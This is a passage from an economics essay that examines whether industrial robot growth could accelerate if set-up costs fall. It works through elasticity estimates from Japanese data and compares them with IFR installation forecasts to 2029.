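The early stages of a robot boom could easily go unnoticed in national statistics, though. At the 2017 average price of $27,000, the world's 5 million industrial robots would be worth about $135 billion, or 0.4% of the $34 trillion of U.S. capital in Binder's tables. If their number doubled every year for three years, they would still be worth about 3% of that total. Such growth would show up in yearly additions to the robot stock long before it showed up in productivity figures.

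### If robots no longer need a programmer for each task

The main reason to expect a different future is that an ordinary industrial robot is expensive to put to work. Engineers have to program its movements, build a safe space around it and arrange for parts to arrive in the right position. A car maker can spread that expense over hundreds of thousands of identical welds, but a workshop that makes 50 of one thing and then 50 of another usually can't.

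Because of these set-up costs, buyers' response to robot prices may understate how strongly they would respond if both the arm and its set-up got cheaper. Suppose an arm costs $30,000 and setting it up costs another $60,000. A 1% fall in the price of the arm then lowers the full cost by only a third of a percent. If buyers respond by buying 1.54% more robots, as in Japan, their elasticity of demand with respect to the full cost is about 4.6.

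A robot that could learn a new job from a few instructions would have hardly any set-up cost, so nearly everything the buyer paid for would get cheaper as production grew. With an elasticity of 4.6, *a* would be 0.22, and a cost reduction of 14% per doubling would be enough for runaway growth. Unitree's four-legged robots have had slightly larger reductions than that. The split between arm and set-up costs is invented, and if set-up costs fell along with robot prices during the 40 years of Japanese data, the true elasticity is lower. But the example shows that the same record could fit both saturation for programmed arms and acceleration for robots that need no programming.

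A wider market would also weaken the comparison with South Korea, because the limit of 35 million robots assumes that they stay in manufacturing.

However, every robot on sale still has some set-up costs. At the start of 2026, even UBTech's Walker S2 needed a person to change its hands between tasks. Humanoid makers are aiming first for factory jobs in handling materials and tending machines, which most new industrial robots already do. In those jobs, a general-purpose robot has to compete with cheaper robot arms as well as with workers.

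IFR expects easier programming and better AI to bring in new kinds of customers, but it doesn't forecast a sudden change. It predicts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7.6% a year from 2025, and at that rate installations would double about every nine and a half years.
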